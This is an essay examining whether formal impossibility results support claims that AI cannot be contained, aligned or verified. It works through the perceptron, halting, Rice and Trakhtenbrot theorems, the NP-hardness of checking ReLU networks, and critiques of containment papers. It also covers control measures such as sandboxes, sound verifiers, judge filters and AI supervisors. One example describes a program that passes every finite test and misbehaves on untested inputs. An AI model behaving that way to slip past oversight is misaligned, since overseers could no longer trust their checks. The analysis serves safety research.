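# When formal impossibility results do and do not support claims about AI safety

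## What an impossibility theorem says and how it becomes a claim about AI

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing in a defined class meets a stated set of requirements. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of conditions that most people would want it to meet. More recent theorems show that when two groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, the risk scores that courts and banks use cannot meet several common fairness criteria at once unless they predict perfectly.

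Writers on AI safety often cite such results to argue that nobody can contain an AI system, align it with human intentions, make it truthful or make it fair. Hardly anyone disputes the theorems, but people do dispute whether they apply. A proof about all possible programs may not bear on one particular neural network, and settling whether it does takes an argument outside the proof. AI research has a well-documented early case of such an argument going wrong.

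### The perceptron theorem

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early kind of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. The basic unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Rosenblatt had shown that if any setting of the weights does a task, training will find one in a finite number of steps. That left open which tasks have such a setting.

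A unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can compute AND (output 1 only when both inputs are 1) with both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5. It cannot compute "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. To compute XOR with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, the unit must output 0 for (0, 0), so *t* is at least 0. It must output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit outputs 1 for (1, 1), where XOR requires 0.

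Adding one "hidden" unit between input and output solves the problem. The unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the direct connections and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the inputs (1, 1), and the output is correct in all four cases. Researchers knew this well before the book appeared. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, cites a 1961 review that used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and recommended adding layers.

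Minsky and Papert proved a more general result than the XOR example. Their perceptrons had a layer of fixed intermediate units, each connected to some of the points of an input picture, and only the final unit learned. They called the largest number of points feeding any one intermediate unit the perceptron's *order*, and asked how the order must grow as the picture grows. XOR is the two-point case of parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd. To compute parity, at least one intermediate unit must connect to every point, so the order must equal the number of points in the picture.

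*Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) sets out the proof. Shuffling the points does not change the parity, so one can average the weights over all shuffles without making the answers wrong. The final sum is then a polynomial in the number of black points, with degree no higher than the perceptron's order. To be right every time, the polynomial must cross the threshold each time that number rises by one. A picture of *n* points therefore requires *n* crossings, which means the polynomial has degree at least *n*.

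### How readers took it

The theorem covers networks with one layer of adjustable weights and intermediate units that each depend on a limited part of the input. Many readers took it to apply to neural networks in general, and Minsky and Papert partly encouraged this reading. They proved nothing about networks with several adjustable layers, but offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which they invited others to confirm or reject. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure".

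Their pessimism had a real basis, because nobody had a dependable rule for training the hidden units. Bernard Widrow, whose group at Stanford spent years on the problem, told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Back-propagation was the method that eventually spread. It works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* that, unlike the older perceptron procedure, it could create useful new features. Their companion chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, noted that a large enough set of hidden units, with the right connections, can produce any required mapping from input to output, including XOR. Today's language models are multilayer networks trained by back-propagation.

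None of this refuted the 1969 theorem. A deep network can compute parity by taking the XOR of each pair of points, then the XOR of those results, and so on, with no unit needing more than three inputs. The theorem does not apply to this network because the network is not a perceptron in the book's sense. The essay *The Perceptron Controversy* makes the general point that a single unit can compute NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1), and any logical function can be built from NANDs.

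The damage done by the misreading is harder to establish. The Open University repeats the common account, in which the book ended the generous funding of perceptrons and AI research as a whole then slowed. But Olazaran's interviews indicate that the decline began earlier. Widrow had turned to other engineering problems by the mid-1960s. The group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up its neural network project around 1966, as its money ran out, and moved to robotics. Marvin Denicoff had been at the US Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, and recalled that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money "well before" the book came out. A colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget, which restricted military research money to work of direct military relevance.

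The book's main arguments may still have played a part, because they were circulating by the mid-1960s, and Olazaran thinks they contributed to the crisis before they were published. Minsky later said that the book "put a stop" to papers on perceptrons, and Papert wrote in 1988 that the field had appropriated their work "as a proof that neural nets were universally bad".

*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, reports that the leading association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Those figures cover AI of every kind, so they are evidence against a collapse of the whole field but don't show what happened to neural networks within it. Most likely, research on neural networks was already in trouble for technical and financial reasons, and a theorem that people misread as general then made the trouble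 look permanent.

### Theorem, bridge premise and claim

Arguments of this kind combine a *theorem*, a *claim*, and a *bridge premise* that connects them. In the perceptron case, the theorem was that perceptrons of limited order cannot compute parity on large pictures. The claim was that neural networks were a dead end. The bridge premise was the unproved statement that real neural networks, and the real purposes people had for them, fit the theorem's definitions. The proof does not support the bridge premise, and the claim can be no more certain than that premise, however rigorous the theorem.

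A bridge premise can be wrong about the system or about the purpose. The perceptron argument was wrong about the system, because the networks worth building had more layers than the theorem covered. Block argued that it was also wrong about the purpose. He pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or even number of dots, so failure at parity is a strange reason to reject a model of human perception.

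The conditions that a proof relies on are the theorem's *hypotheses*. For the parity theorem, they included a single adjustable layer, a cap on the order, and the requirement of a correct answer on every picture. If a system doesn't meet one of the hypotheses, the theorem doesn't establish whether the system can do the task. A network with many layers is therefore outside the parity theorem's scope, but this does not show that anyone can train the network, which remained a fair objection for about fifteen years after 1969. Likewise, refuting an impossibility argument about AI safety does not show that the system is safe.

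A subtler mistake concerns the order of the words "every" and "there is". Consider a *verifier*, a procedure that takes a system's description and reports whether the system has some property, such as never deleting a file. Compare two statements:

- For every verifier there is a program it misjudges.
- There is a program that every verifier misjudges.

Turing's theorem and its relatives show that for every verifier there is a program that defeats it. No single program defeats every verifier. Suppose the question is whether a program ever deletes a file. If one verifier always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", one of them is right about any given program. Neither is useful, since nobody knows which to believe, but their existence means that the theorem does not place any particular program beyond verification. The theorem therefore leaves room for engineers to prove a particular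 program safe, especially one that they wrote with the proof in mind.

The parity theorem has the same structure. Perceptrons of any fixed order cannot compute parity once the pictures have enough points, but a perceptron whose order equals the number of points always can.

### Computability and hardness

Many theorems that people apply to AI concern Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine stops with the right output for every input. Ignoring memory limits, ordinary programming languages can express exactly the same functions.

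A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* when no single program answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is whether a program halts. The proof, discussed with the arguments about containing AI, derives a contradiction by applying a supposed halting-checker to a program built from it. Only a question with infinitely many possible inputs can be undecidable, because for any finite list of inputs, some program stores the right answers in a table.

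Some decidable questions still take too many steps to answer in practice. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, usually in the *worst case*, meaning the hardest input of each size, even if that input is rare in practice. Suppose we want to know whether any assignment of true and false to 100 variables makes a logical formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are about 10³⁰ of them, and no known method is fast on all formulas. The general problem, for formulas of any size, is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Computer scientists believe that no method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly.

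A method may still be fast on the instances people care about. According to Communications of the ACM, when AI researchers in the 1970s began to analyse their problems in these terms, they found that the key problems in planning, learning and game playing were of this kind or worse. Progress afterwards was slow and came through methods that worked in some cases and not in others.

### Trained networks and agents

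A *trained network* is a neural network whose weights were fixed by training. It stores each weight with finite precision and accepts inputs only up to some maximum length. These facts matter for theorems about computability. An ordinary trained network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. It also has only finitely many possible inputs, so any yes-or-no question about which outputs it gives to which inputs is decidable by running it on all of them.

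Nobody could actually try every input, because a language model that accepts 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length alone. For a single trained network, the serious obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, which theorems about hardness address more closely than theorems about undecidability.

The situation is different when the network runs as an *agent*, a system that chooses actions. A program feeds the network an input, carries out the action specified in the output, such as running code or writing to a file, and includes the result in the next input. Minsky and Papert's book contains a small example of what a loop and a memory can add. Perceptrons of any fixed order cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece, but Liu describes a simple robot from the book that can do so by moving across the picture and storing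 at most two locations at a time.

If the memory can grow without limit, a network in a loop can imitate a Turing machine, and questions about what the agent will *ever* do can become undecidable. Real disks are finite, and operators can stop a run after a fixed number of steps. Such limits leave only finitely many cases, so the questions are decidable in principle by checking every case, but there are far too many to check in practice. The bridge premise therefore includes the assumption that unlimited memory is a fair idealisation of a real agent, and that assumption needs its own argument. To predict an agent's behaviour, a verifier also needs a description of the web pages, messages and output of other programs that the agent takes in, and usually there is none.

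### A survey of impossibility results

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) gathered more than forty results and conjectures they considered relevant to AI and sorted them into five classes by the mechanism that produces the impossibility.

| Class | Source of the impossibility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite rules cannot settle every question in an infinite domain | Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result on halting to other properties of what programs compute |
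| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce identical observations | Behaviour alone does not separate a person's preferences from the way the person plans |
| Induction | Finite experience fits too many hypotheses | No-free-lunch theorems: averaged uniformly over all problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Trade-offs | Desirable criteria conflict | Arrow's theorem on voting |
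| Intractability | Solutions exist but cost too much | "No-flattening" theorems: shallow networks lose efficiency when they approximate deep ones |

The survey is more open about weak points than many arguments that cite such results. It lists whether each item has a proof, and several do not. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it, is listed as unproved. The result that advanced systems must be unexplainable depends on the doubtful bridge premise that an explanation is a proof.

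Yampolskiy had also argued elsewhere that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence. The survey acknowledges that the proof covers only "explicit control", in which the system takes orders literally, and that it would apply equally to controlling another person or oneself. Since people can control themselves in the ordinary sense, the proof must use "control" in a much more demanding sense than the one people have in mind when they worry about AI.

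Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from the deductive class that 100% guarantees of security are unobtainable, because deductive systems have limits and because AI operates in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. The limits of deduction rule out a universal method that would certify every safe program and reject every unsafe one, but they still allow certainty about some particular programs. For example, a program that ignores its input, prints a word and stops will certainly halt. The conclusion that no system can have a 100% guarantee therefore rests mostly on the point about the physical world. That point is a good one, since a proof about software holds only as far as its assumptions about hardware, users and surroundings hold, but it is an argument about modelling and does not depend on Turing's proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but do not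 say how high the probability would have to be.

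## The halting problem, Rice's theorem and the claim that AI cannot be contained or aligned

The best-known mathematical argument against controlling AI builds on Turing's result on the halting problem. The argument is that an AI system is a program and no procedure can predict what every program will do, so nobody can establish that an AI system is safe. The second premise is a theorem, and its short proof helps show how the conclusion goes beyond it.

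### The halting problem

Suppose somebody has written a program, Halts, that takes the text of any program P and an input x. It always finishes, and it correctly answers whether P would eventually stop on x. Since a program is a piece of text, P can also serve as its own input. We can then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and does the following:

1. It uses Halts to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
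2. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts returns "stops" and stops if Halts returns "loops forever". Halts is wrong either way, so no program can do what we supposed Halts could.

This is a *diagonal argument*, a proof that builds an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. The list here is a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, and each cell shows whether the row's program stops when given the column's text. The cells on the diagonal show whether each program stops when given its own text. Contrary does the opposite in each case, so it differs from every row.

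Running a program for long enough will confirm that it stops, if it does, but can't confirm that it never stops, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. Many programs that never stop are easy to recognise, such as one whose only instruction is to repeat itself, but no method recognises them all.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. His theorem concerns *semantic properties*, which are properties of what a program computes, such as answering "yes" to at least one input. Having fewer than 100 lines is not a semantic property, because it depends on how the code is written. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

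The proof is a *reduction*: it shows that anyone who could check the property could also solve the halting problem. Let Silent be a program that loops forever on every input, and suppose for now that Silent lacks the property. Let Good be some program that has it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a new program that takes any input y and follows two steps:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
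2. Run Good on y and give Good's answer.

If M halts on w, the new program computes what Good computes, so it has the property. If M never halts on w, the new program never gets past step 1, so it behaves like Silent and lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore reveal whether M halts on w, for every M and every w, and Turing proved that no program can do this. If Silent has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

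### A program with two lines

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this method to a hypothetical superintelligence, an agent far more capable than the best human minds. They asked whether any procedure could take an arbitrary program and its input and decide whether running it would harm people. Their proof uses a program, HaltHarm, with two lines:

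1. Run program T on input I.
2. Call HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm runs T on input I and then harms people. If T adds two numbers, HaltHarm reaches the second step, but if T loops forever, it never does. T itself does no harm, because Alfonseca and colleagues treat it as a Turing machine with no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a procedure that could detect harm in every program would solve the halting problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise treat the undecidability of harmful properties as a corollary of Rice's theorem.

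The theorem is correct, but the paper's title depends on an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A sealed box that blocks every action would not count. They object, reasonably, that complete isolation throws away the benefits of having the machine. They prove that no filter can block every harmful run while allowing every harmless one. The first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), had a section headed "Containment is incomputable". In 2021 the heading became "Total containment is incomputable", which is closer to what the proof supports.

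Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume the bridge premise. Because a superintelligence and its surroundings are "arbitrarily complex", they assume that the superintelligence can run any program, that its input may contain any program, and that HarmHumans() is among the things it can do. This makes the argument stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If one fixed system will run whatever program it receives, predicting its response to each possible input is as hard as predicting every program.

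But people who ask whether a system is safe usually want to know whether *any* input leads to harm. That question is easy to answer for a system that would run HaltHarm with any T. The system is unsafe, because somebody could give it a T that halts.

An earlier argument about machine ethics and autonomous weapons had already used the halting problem in a similar way. In 2014 Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler described an artificial variant of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram. A robot has two options, one of them clearly better, but no algorithm can always work out which. The result must cover infinitely many situations, because in any single situation either a program that always chooses left or one that always chooses right would be correct.

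### The claim that misalignment is inevitable

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues made a more sweeping claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026. They announced "a mathematical proof of the inevitability of misalignment" and argued that, because nobody can force AI systems into alignment, people should cultivate a variety of competing agents that keep one another in check.

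*Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution* gives the proof, another reduction, in its Supplementary Information. For any program M and input x, there is an agent that internally simulates M on x. The agent's output stays the same once M stops, but keeps changing if M never stops. A procedure that could tell, for every agent, whether its outputs eventually stop changing would therefore solve the halting problem.

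Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend the conclusion from agents of this special design to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent that runs on a large language model. The reduction does not support that extension, because it shows only that no single procedure is right about every agent. People may still be able to tell whether a particular agent has settled down, as they plainly can with one that always returns the same sentence.

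Settling down is also different from alignment, because an agent could settle permanently on harmful advice or keep varying its harmless answers forever. Even if alignment is undecidable, misalignment would not be inevitable, just as many programs halt although halting is undecidable. The article also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which raise separate issues.

The experiment in the article does not fill these gaps. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten debates on ethical questions in two versions. One version used commercial models and a human provocateur, and the other used openly available models, two of which had instructions to argue for subversive positions. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, lists the questions, which include euthanasia,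 universal basic income and factory farming. The researchers scored 1,029 comments for emotional tone, meaning and complexity, and counted a sharp drop in a combined stability score as a change of opinion. The open models changed their opinions often, while the commercial models rarely did. The open models' comments also fell into more than 12 clusters of meaning, compared with at most five for the commercial models.

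Ten debates among a few models cannot test the theorem, which concerns whether one procedure could predict the long-run behaviour of every possible agent. No agent's behaviour depended on whether some other program halts. Each debate ended after at most 50 comments, so nobody observed whether the outputs would have settled in the long run. If anything, the results count against the broad claim. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute the commercial models' steadiness to their developers' guardrails, which suggests that developers can keep behaviour within bounds, at least on the topics debated.

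Their proposed remedy also has problems. In the supplement, they claim that the probability of all agents turning harmful falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, assuming the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives. But models that learned from much the same text are unlikely to be independent, and a single harmful agent may be enough to cause a disaster.

### Particular programs and arbitrary programs

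The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in February 2021. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* mainly argues that engineers only need to know about the particular program they are working with and do not need a procedure for judging arbitrary programs. CSER compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

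An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used to show how hard containment would be now supports this reply. A *busy beaver* is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 mathematicians knew them only for machines with up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The proof combined tests that ruled out many machines at once with separate arguments for individual machines.

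In its response, CSER called complex programs with unintended consequences "a great potential source of risk". It concluded only that computability theory does not make work to reduce that risk pointless, and it did not claim that advanced AI will be predictable in practice.

### Verifiers that are sound but incomplete

Many programs can also be checked automatically without contradicting Rice's theorem. A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that lacks the property in question, and *complete* if it approves every system that has it. Rice's theorem shows that for semantic properties, no verifier can be sound, be complete and always give an answer. It still allows a verifier that is sound and always answers but rejects some systems that have the property.

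Suppose the only way for a program to do harm is to call one unsafe function. A cautious verifier could read the code and approve a program only if no part of it has access to that function. It would treat four programs as follows:

| Program | Does it ever call the unsafe function? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Print a greeting and stop | No | Approve |
| Run any program T without access to the unsafe function, then print the result | No | Approve |
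| Loop forever, then call the unsafe function | No | Reject |
| Add 2 and 2, then call the unsafe function | Yes | Reject |

The verifier rejects HaltHarm for every T. The only safe programs it rejects this way are those that loop forever before they reach their harmful line, and nobody would need such a program.

The verifier's verdict on the program that runs T and prints the result is correct whatever T does. The verifier reaches this verdict without running anything, although Alfonseca and colleagues assume that predicting harm requires simulating the program. Their own proof relies on a similar guarantee, because it assumes that T cannot hurt anyone while isolated.

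Engineers have obtained guarantees of this kind for useful software, including the operating-system kernel seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls each program's access to memory and devices. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. Later proofs established that a correctly configured seL4 stops applications from reading or changing each other's data without permission. This holds for any applications, including ones that nobody has analysed.

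Some software written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, can be proved correct. C is Turing-complete apart from limits on memory, and the seL4 kernel, which is written mostly in C, has such a proof. This weakens the case Alfonseca and colleagues made for dismissing formal verification, the practice of proving software correct. They argued that it works only for "highly restricted classes of programs" and that a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language.

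Still, seL4 is very different from an AI system. The team designed the kernel with the proof in mind, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines and assumes, among other things, that the hardware works correctly. A trained network's weights are not written by hand, and nobody has specified "harms people" nearly as precisely as a kernel's behavior can be specified. These are serious obstacles to verifying AI, but they do not come from Rice's theorem.

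### Systems that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no verifier can judge every AI system. They restate the diagonal argument using a model that contains the verifier's code, runs the verifier on itself, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. The model must be able to run the verifier to do this, so this particular argument can fail against a verifier that needs more time or memory than the model has.

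They propose building systems that have the desired property from the start. Designers would begin with a finite set of components that provably have the property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, and all of them would have the property. Halting fits this scheme well because a finite stack of network layers must halt if each layer does.

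It is less clear that alignment is preserved when components are combined. A component that finds weaknesses in software and one that runs code might each be harmless alone but do damage together. Melo and colleagues do not provide a set of operations that preserves alignment in general, and they leave the application to language models for future work.

Melo and colleagues describe a filter that works for any model that always halts. A *judge function* takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The system releases the model's output if the judge accepts it, and otherwise releases a stock reply that the judge accepts. As long as the judge also halts, the system releases only outputs that the judge accepts. Melo and colleagues identify writing the judge as the main practical difficulty. Writing one that recognised every harmful output would already solve most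 of the alignment problem.

The title of their paper overstates what halting achieves. Take any program M, and write a second program that receives a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and prints "bad" if M has stopped by then and "good" if it has not. This second program halts on every input. It prints "bad" for at least one input if and only if M halts, so no procedure can correctly decide, for each program of this kind, whether it ever prints "bad".

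The examples that Melo and colleagues give are decidable because they also fix the input length, which leaves a finite number of cases to check, as with any trained network.

Running the network in an agent's loop can remove the guarantee of halting, as Melo and colleagues point out, and an agent that writes its own code can create further loops. Their simplest remedy is a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps.

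Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the agent the utility function *U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter because it works only if the agent maximises *U*. It therefore assumes that a trained system pursues the objective its designers chose, which is the question the paper set out to address. Melo and colleagues state that halting makes alignment decidable but does not bring it about.

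### Agents that write and run code

CSER's response has a similar weak point. It suggests that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, but agents now routinely write and run programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption is therefore more realistic on this point, at least if one ignores memory limits.

Even so, an operator can limit what an agent's code can do without predicting what it will do. The operator can run the code in a sandbox, an environment that blocks access to anything the code has no permission to use. The guarantee is then about the sandbox, which stays the same whatever code the agent writes. A verified kernel can help enforce that guarantee.

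Another method is *proof-carrying code*, in which the agent may run a program only if it supplies a proof that the program is safe. The proof may be hard to find, but a simple checker can confirm it. The agent cannot run a safe program without finding a short enough proof, so this verification is also sound but incomplete.

Both methods become less useful as the agent's legitimate work requires more access. An agent that handles a company's email must be able to send messages, and a fraudulent message needs the same permission as an honest one, so a sandbox cannot distinguish them. Somebody would have to specify the difference, including how messages affect the people who read them. Alfonseca and colleagues rightly stress that a superintelligence would take in the state of the world and act on it, but this is a problem of specification and modelling more than of halting.

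### Trakhtenbrot's theorem, self-modification and supervisors

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), Gumbau Mezquita tried to rule out these workarounds. He defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and can modify itself without restriction.

He argues against Melo and colleagues using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether it holds in all finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations among them. The proof again starts from the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a statement that describes a run of M, from start to halt, on a finite grid of times and memory cells. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when M halts.

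Gumbau Mezquita infers that finite hardware does not make safety verifiable, because no algorithm can certify safety "across all possible finite hardware configurations". Although each configuration is finite, there are infinitely many of them, with no limit on their size. A real system, however, runs on particular machines with a particular amount of memory.

He concedes that certifying "any specific, fixed finite structure" is decidable by exhaustive search, but argues that self-modification could move the system into a different configuration. However, a fixed limit on the system's memory leaves only finitely many configurations to check, so the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation the search requires, which he also emphasises.

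His theorem on self-modification applies Rice's theorem to a fixed rule that assigns each program a successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, then no procedure can determine for every program whether its successor has the same safety status.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the program itself is known to be safe. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule for producing successors always yields a program that answers the input 0 at most. Every successor is therefore known in advance to be unsafe. The original question is undecidable in this case only because no algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether that program is safe. Other rules do make the successor's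 safety undecidable, but again only across a whole class of starting programs.

Developers can also choose the rule. If a system adopts a change only when a sound verifier approves it, a safe program never becomes unsafe and the theorem does not apply. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem may not cover systems that permit only certain changes, though he notes that such systems give up some capacity for self-improvement. He also considers a system that pauses after every change until a verifier has checked the new version. Companies that fix a model's weights before release and evaluate each new version already follow a loose form of this procedure, although their evaluations fall far short of proof.

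He then considers whether one AI could supervise another. He argues that a supervisor able to fully check a general AI must itself be general and self-modifying, so its own reliability is just as uncertain. Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because any finite chain of them still has an unverified system at the top.

The argument assumes that supervisors modify themselves, but developers could freeze them. It also assumes that a supervisor must match the power of the system it checks, but checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one, and some proof-checking programs are small enough for people to inspect.

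Gumbau Mezquita's argument against weaker supervisors covers only those that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. His example is simple and correct. A program that behaves well on inputs 0 to *t* and badly on all others will pass every test that uses only inputs up to *t*. A verifier that reads the code can do better, because it can establish facts about infinitely many inputs at once, for instance by showing that a program ignores its input.

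This is probably the paper's most useful point for people who work with trained networks. Developers rely mainly on testing because they cannot yet read a large network's weights well enough to prove much about its behaviour, and no finite set of tests rules out bad behaviour on other inputs. Gumbau Mezquita writes that whether a particular system misbehaves on those untested inputs is an empirical question that no universal theorem can settle in advance.

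### A news report from October 2026

The inference from a result about all programs to a claim about any given AI has also appeared in the press. On 4 October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published an article in Russian, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("Impossibility of Creating Absolutely Safe AI Proved Mathematically"). The writer attributed the finding to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but did not give the study's author or title.

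The article presents two obstacles. One is the explosive growth in the number of combinations to check, as when a salesman looks for the shortest route through 20 or 30 cities. The other is Rice's theorem, which the writer describes more or less correctly as a limit on programs that analyse arbitrary code. The writer then concludes that nobody can prove mathematically that an AI will always behave safely. Rice's theorem does not support that conclusion, for the same reason that Turing's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program halts.

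Rice's paper appeared in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* in 1953, so the "study" is most likely that paper, which predates the term "artificial intelligence". This is an inference, since the article does not identify the study, and its passages on quantum computing must have come from another source.

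## Computational hardness: checking a finite network and learning human-level ability

Rice's theorem does not cover a trained network with inputs of limited size, so an argument against verifying one has to be about how much computation it would take. Computer scientists have proved that checking networks is computationally hard in general, and a similar proof is the basis for an argument that nobody can produce human-like AI by training on data.

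### The cost of checking every input

Melo and colleagues point out that a network whose inputs are *L* bits long has 2^*L* possible inputs. Trying them all is impractical even for very small networks. For example, the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, take only five numbers, which describe an encounter between two aircraft. If each number is 32 bits long, *L* is 160 and there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible inputs. A computer that ran the network a billion billion times per second would need about 5 × 10²² years to try them all, more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

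A verifier can do better by handling many inputs at once. The ACAS Xu networks are built from *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern leads to a forbidden output. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these patterns never occur, but a verifier has to establish that.

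### Why checking a ReLU network is NP-complete

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and its solutions can be checked quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the result but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

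The problem is to decide whether any allowed input makes a network produce an output in a given set. One list of linear inequalities defines the allowed inputs, and another defines the set of outputs. To verify a safety property, an engineer makes the second list describe the bad outputs. The property holds if no allowed input produces one.

If a bad input exists, the on/off pattern of the ReLUs is a short piece of evidence for it. Given the pattern, a fast method for linear problems confirms that a bad input exists. Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as the evidence but did not show that it could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange's argument also fills that gap.

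To show that the problem is NP-hard, the proof turns logical formulas into networks. The formulas are of a kind called 3-SAT: a list of clauses that must all be true, each made of three terms joined by "or". Testing whether such a formula can be true is NP-hard. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the formula as follows:

- "Not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*.
- "*x* or *y* or *z*" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y* − *z*). This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise.
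- The output unit adds up the clauses. If there are *m* clauses, the formula is true exactly when the total is *m*.

If inputs were limited to 0 and 1, a verifier that could tell whether the output ever reaches *m* would therefore solve 3-SAT. But a network also accepts fractions. For example, no assignment satisfies the formula "(X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X)", yet when *x* is ½, each clause comes to 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1, so the output still reaches *m* = 2.

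Katz and colleagues tried to restrict each input *x* to values near 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(*ε* − *x*) + ReLU(*x* + *ε* − 1) to lie between 0 and *ε*, where *ε* is a small number. But when *ε* = 0.1 and *x* = ½, both terms are 0, so ½ meets the condition. Sälzer and Lange instead require ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) − ½ to equal 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between *x* and ½, so the condition holds only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had also repaired this part of the proof in a later version of their article.

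Restricting engineers to simple architectures would not remove the hardness. Sälzer and Lange proved that it remains for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and also for networks whose weights are limited to zero, one positive value, and one negative value.

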